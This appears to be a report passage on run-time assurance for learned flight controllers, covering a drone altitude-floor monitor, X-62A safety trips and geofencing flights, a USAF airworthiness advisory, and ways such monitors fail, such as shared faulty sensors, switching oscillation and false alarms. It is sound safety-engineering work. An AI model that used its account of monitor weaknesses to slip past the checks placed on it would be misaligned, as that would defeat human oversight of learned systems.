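*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a design in which engineers verify everything except the learned component. They can do this because the backup doesn't have to match the learned component's abilities, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A backup that only levels the wings and flies in circles may need just a few pages of requirements.

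The hardest design decision is when to switch to the backup controller. A drone diving steeply at 201 meters hasn't yet broken a 200-meter minimum altitude, but it can no longer avoid doing so. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that engineers define a smaller recovery region, the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe, and switch at its edge. Aircraft used backup controllers before they used machine learning. The Boeing 777, for example, runs a complex controller alongside one based on the control laws of the earlier 747.

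### An altitude floor for the drone

Suppose the contractor replaces the drone's autopilot with a trained model that decides where to fly, and the specification says the drone must never descend below 200 meters. The backup pulls the drone out of its descent and holds it level. If the drone is descending at speed v, takes t seconds to respond, and then slows its descent at a rate a, it loses

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

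A drone descending at 15 meters per second loses 7.5 meters during a half-second response time and another 22.5 meters during a pull-up at 5 meters per second squared, for a total of 30 meters. The monitor adds 5 meters for altimeter error.

| Descent speed (meters per second) | Height lost in the recovery | Altitude at which the backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 210 m |
| 15 | 30 m | 235 m |
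| 25 | 75 m | 280 m |

A real monitor also has to allow for the model steepening the dive during that half second. If the descent speed rose from 15 to 17.5 meters per second, the drone would lose about 9 more meters of altitude.

An auditor can trace the 200-meter requirement to this formula, the formula to a short function, and the function to a test. Structural coverage is useful again because the monitor contains a real decision. The auditor can do all of this without knowing anything about the model's weights.

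| Requirement | What has to meet it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never descend below 200 meters | Monitor, switch and backup | Traced code, analysis of the formula, flight tests |
| Pull up at 5 meters per second squared at every permitted weight and speed | Backup and airframe | Flight tests at the extremes |
| Search 95% of the assigned area | Trained model | Statistical tests |
| No more than one takeover per flight hour | The whole system | Statistical tests |

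The second is a derived requirement, like the drone's 50-degree cut-off, because it comes from the design of the monitor.

This division also makes retraining easier to approve. The monitor doesn't depend on how the model chooses its route, so the evidence for the floor remains valid when the contractor installs new weights. The control board can concentrate on search coverage and takeovers. But the contractor has to isolate the monitor from the model. If both share a processor and a larger model delays the monitor by a second, a drone descending at 15 meters per second drops another 15 meters before the monitor responds.

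### The floor in flight

Engineers have tested such a floor on a fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights of the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the dogfight tests. In September 2024, their software kept the aircraft above a floor of 18,700 feet and below a ceiling of 22,700 feet while a pilot tried to fly through both.

Their software mixes the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly. It simulates the backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and finds how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the turn began immediately. This distance is the margin. The backup's share of control is

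λ = e^(−β × margin)

and the aircraft receives (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup's. The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take effect. If it were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have less than 1% of the control at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet, and all of it at zero.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the method than for any learned controller, because the software supervised a human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes similar safety software supervising a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

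### No altimeter for missed vehicles

The altitude monitor works because an altimeter measures altitude independently of the model. No instrument on the drone counts the vehicles below it, so a monitor could flag a missed truck only by recognizing the truck. Code that could do that reliably would be a better detector than the one it was monitoring.

Conventional code can still check some of the detector's outputs. It can reject a box 40 meters long, since no truck is that size. But a filter that only removes boxes can't raise the detection rate, and it lowers the rate whenever it removes a correct box. Code that follows vehicles from frame to frame can fill a gap if the detector finds a truck in nine frames and loses it in the tenth, but it can't help with a truck the detector never found.

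Code can also check some of the operating conditions. If the pictures are too dark or the drone is above 600 meters, the software can warn the operator that the tested detection rate doesn't apply. This moves a useful requirement out of the model, but meeting the 90% detection requirement still depends on the model.

There is no suitable backup either. The operator could search the raw video, but nothing would tell the operator when to start.

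Some monitors use machine learning to recognize unusual situations, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) allows. A program office that relies on such a monitor needs behavioral evidence for it too, including how many unfamiliar images it fails to flag.

### The X-62A's safety trips

When learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, the aircraft had a safeguard called "safety trips." According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, these date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, which can cover quantities such as airspeed, roll rate and the load on the airframe. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controls, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot.

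The Air Force Test Pilot School upgraded the aircraft's computers to run the agents but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight test had therefore been "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The school also checked the new equipment before any agent flew. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), the school's research director said that the systems hosting the agents are independent of the F-16's own flight controls, and that early tests confirmed the aircraft still returned to those controls.

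With this protection in place, the team could change the agents quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported updating agents with flight data and flying them again within hours. Crews also uploaded software while the aircraft waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent in the air, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

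Less is public about how these changes were approved. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, coordinated changes to the agents, control laws and onboard software for every flight test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that agents moved to live dogfights only after simulations showed they were routinely safe. Neither account identifies the person or board that approved each version, or the tests a version had to pass between flights. Another program can copy the safeguards but would have to write its own approval procedure.

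A program could start by making the monitor, switch and backup a separate configuration item. The control board would review every change to that item in full. It would use a faster procedure for changes to the model, as long as a new version of the model could not alter or delay the safety code.

The comparison with the drone is limited because the X-62A's last backup is a skilled pilot, who can handle situations that no engineer wrote a rule for. A closer precedent is the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet that a learned agent flew under a "multi-layer safety framework", according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*.

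The trips also protect only the aircraft. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team had to train and test the agents themselves to follow combat training rules and keep clear lines of fire.

Newer tests have given the agents harder tasks. In 2025, according to Aerospace America, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles, training them in simplified simulations before flying them on the X-62A. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing. Even if all 27 succeeded and were independent, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%. The safety trips don't reduce the evidence needed for the intercept task.

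A parallel test that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tried new rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

### The Air Force's airworthiness advisory

Airworthiness certification gives the Air Force an official reason to want such designs. Before an aircraft flies, its program office agrees on a certification basis, the list of criteria the aircraft must meet to be airworthy. Most of the software criteria are in Section 15 of the military handbook MIL-HDBK-516C.

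The U.S. Air Force advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (AA-22-02, 2022) warns that the usual tests and analyses may not verify learned software well enough. Learned functions therefore "typically do not meet all" of the handbook's expectations for verifying software.

The advisory doesn't ban them. It says program offices may have to develop special architectures, along with a tailored set of standards and methods of showing compliance, and it recommends consulting the Air Force's experts early. Runtime assurance is an obvious candidate, though the advisory doesn't name any specific architecture. It also doesn't say which criteria a program may drop or what should replace them, so each program has to negotiate its own terms.

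The Air Force doesn't appear to have replaced the advisory since October 2022. The advisory covers every aircraft the service owns, leases or operates, but only where learned software supports a safety-critical function. That probably includes the drone's learned autopilot but might not include the vehicle detector, because airworthiness concerns safe flight.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2024) takes a similar position. It requires learned components that could affect airworthiness, such as flight controls, to demonstrate reliability, including fail-safe modes, but acknowledges that the specific standards needed to certify them don't yet exist.

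### How the safeguards can fail

A monitor can miss a hazard if its sensors are wrong. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, looked for hazards in a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly in formation with a piloted aircraft. In their design, the network, the collision-avoidance software and the aircraft's safety trips all receive the same position reports, so one wrong report could cause errors in all of them. The drone has the same weakness. If its altimeter stuck at 300 meters, the model could keep commanding a descent while the monitor calculated that there was plenty of room.

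Hobbs and colleagues call for checks that incoming values are reasonable, and for the safety software to hand control to the pilot if it can't produce a safe command. The drone has no pilot, so it could compare the altimeter reading with the height calculated from satellite navigation and a terrain map, and climb if the two differ by more than 20 meters.

Switching between the model and the backup can itself cause problems. If the backup levels the drone at 205 meters and immediately returns control to a model that is still commanding a descent, the drone could repeatedly sink and level off near the floor. Singletary and colleagues saw mild oscillations of this kind while their pilot was pushing against a limit. A latched design avoids rapid switching by keeping the backup in control until the drone meets a set condition, such as climbing to 260 meters.

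The backup also has to keep the drone within every other limit. A steep climb away from the floor might take the drone into airspace reserved for crewed aircraft. Singletary and colleagues chose a level turn partly because it can keep the drone above a floor, below a ceiling and inside a sideways boundary at once.

Frequent takeovers make the drone less useful. If the backup takes over for 40 seconds every ten minutes, the drone loses about 7% of its search time. Singletary and colleagues found that their software began to act relatively far from the floor. They could tune it to act later, but it would then have to override the pilot more sharply near the floor. Hobbs and colleagues recommend setting acceptable rates for both false alarms and missed dangers during design. Without a limit on false alarms, a contractor could satisfy the 200-meter requirement with a drone whose model is rarely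 in control.

Finally, the parts still need testing together. The safety proof behind the X-62A's floor assumes a simplified aircraft and no wind. In the same flights, the software capped the pilot's commands at 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the simplified ones. The Department of Defense lists extra verification among the drawbacks of runtime assurance, along with added complexity and the difficulty of defining safe limits in several dimensions at once.

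Testers can at least choose the hardest cases, such as loading the drone to its maximum weight and using a scripted controller that dives at the floor as fast as the airframe allows. Hobbs and colleagues planned tests with both a scripted controller and the neural network. Scripted dives test whether the recovery works, but only flights with the trained model show how often the model needs it. Testers should repeat those flights after each retraining, since a new version may dive toward the floor more often than the last.
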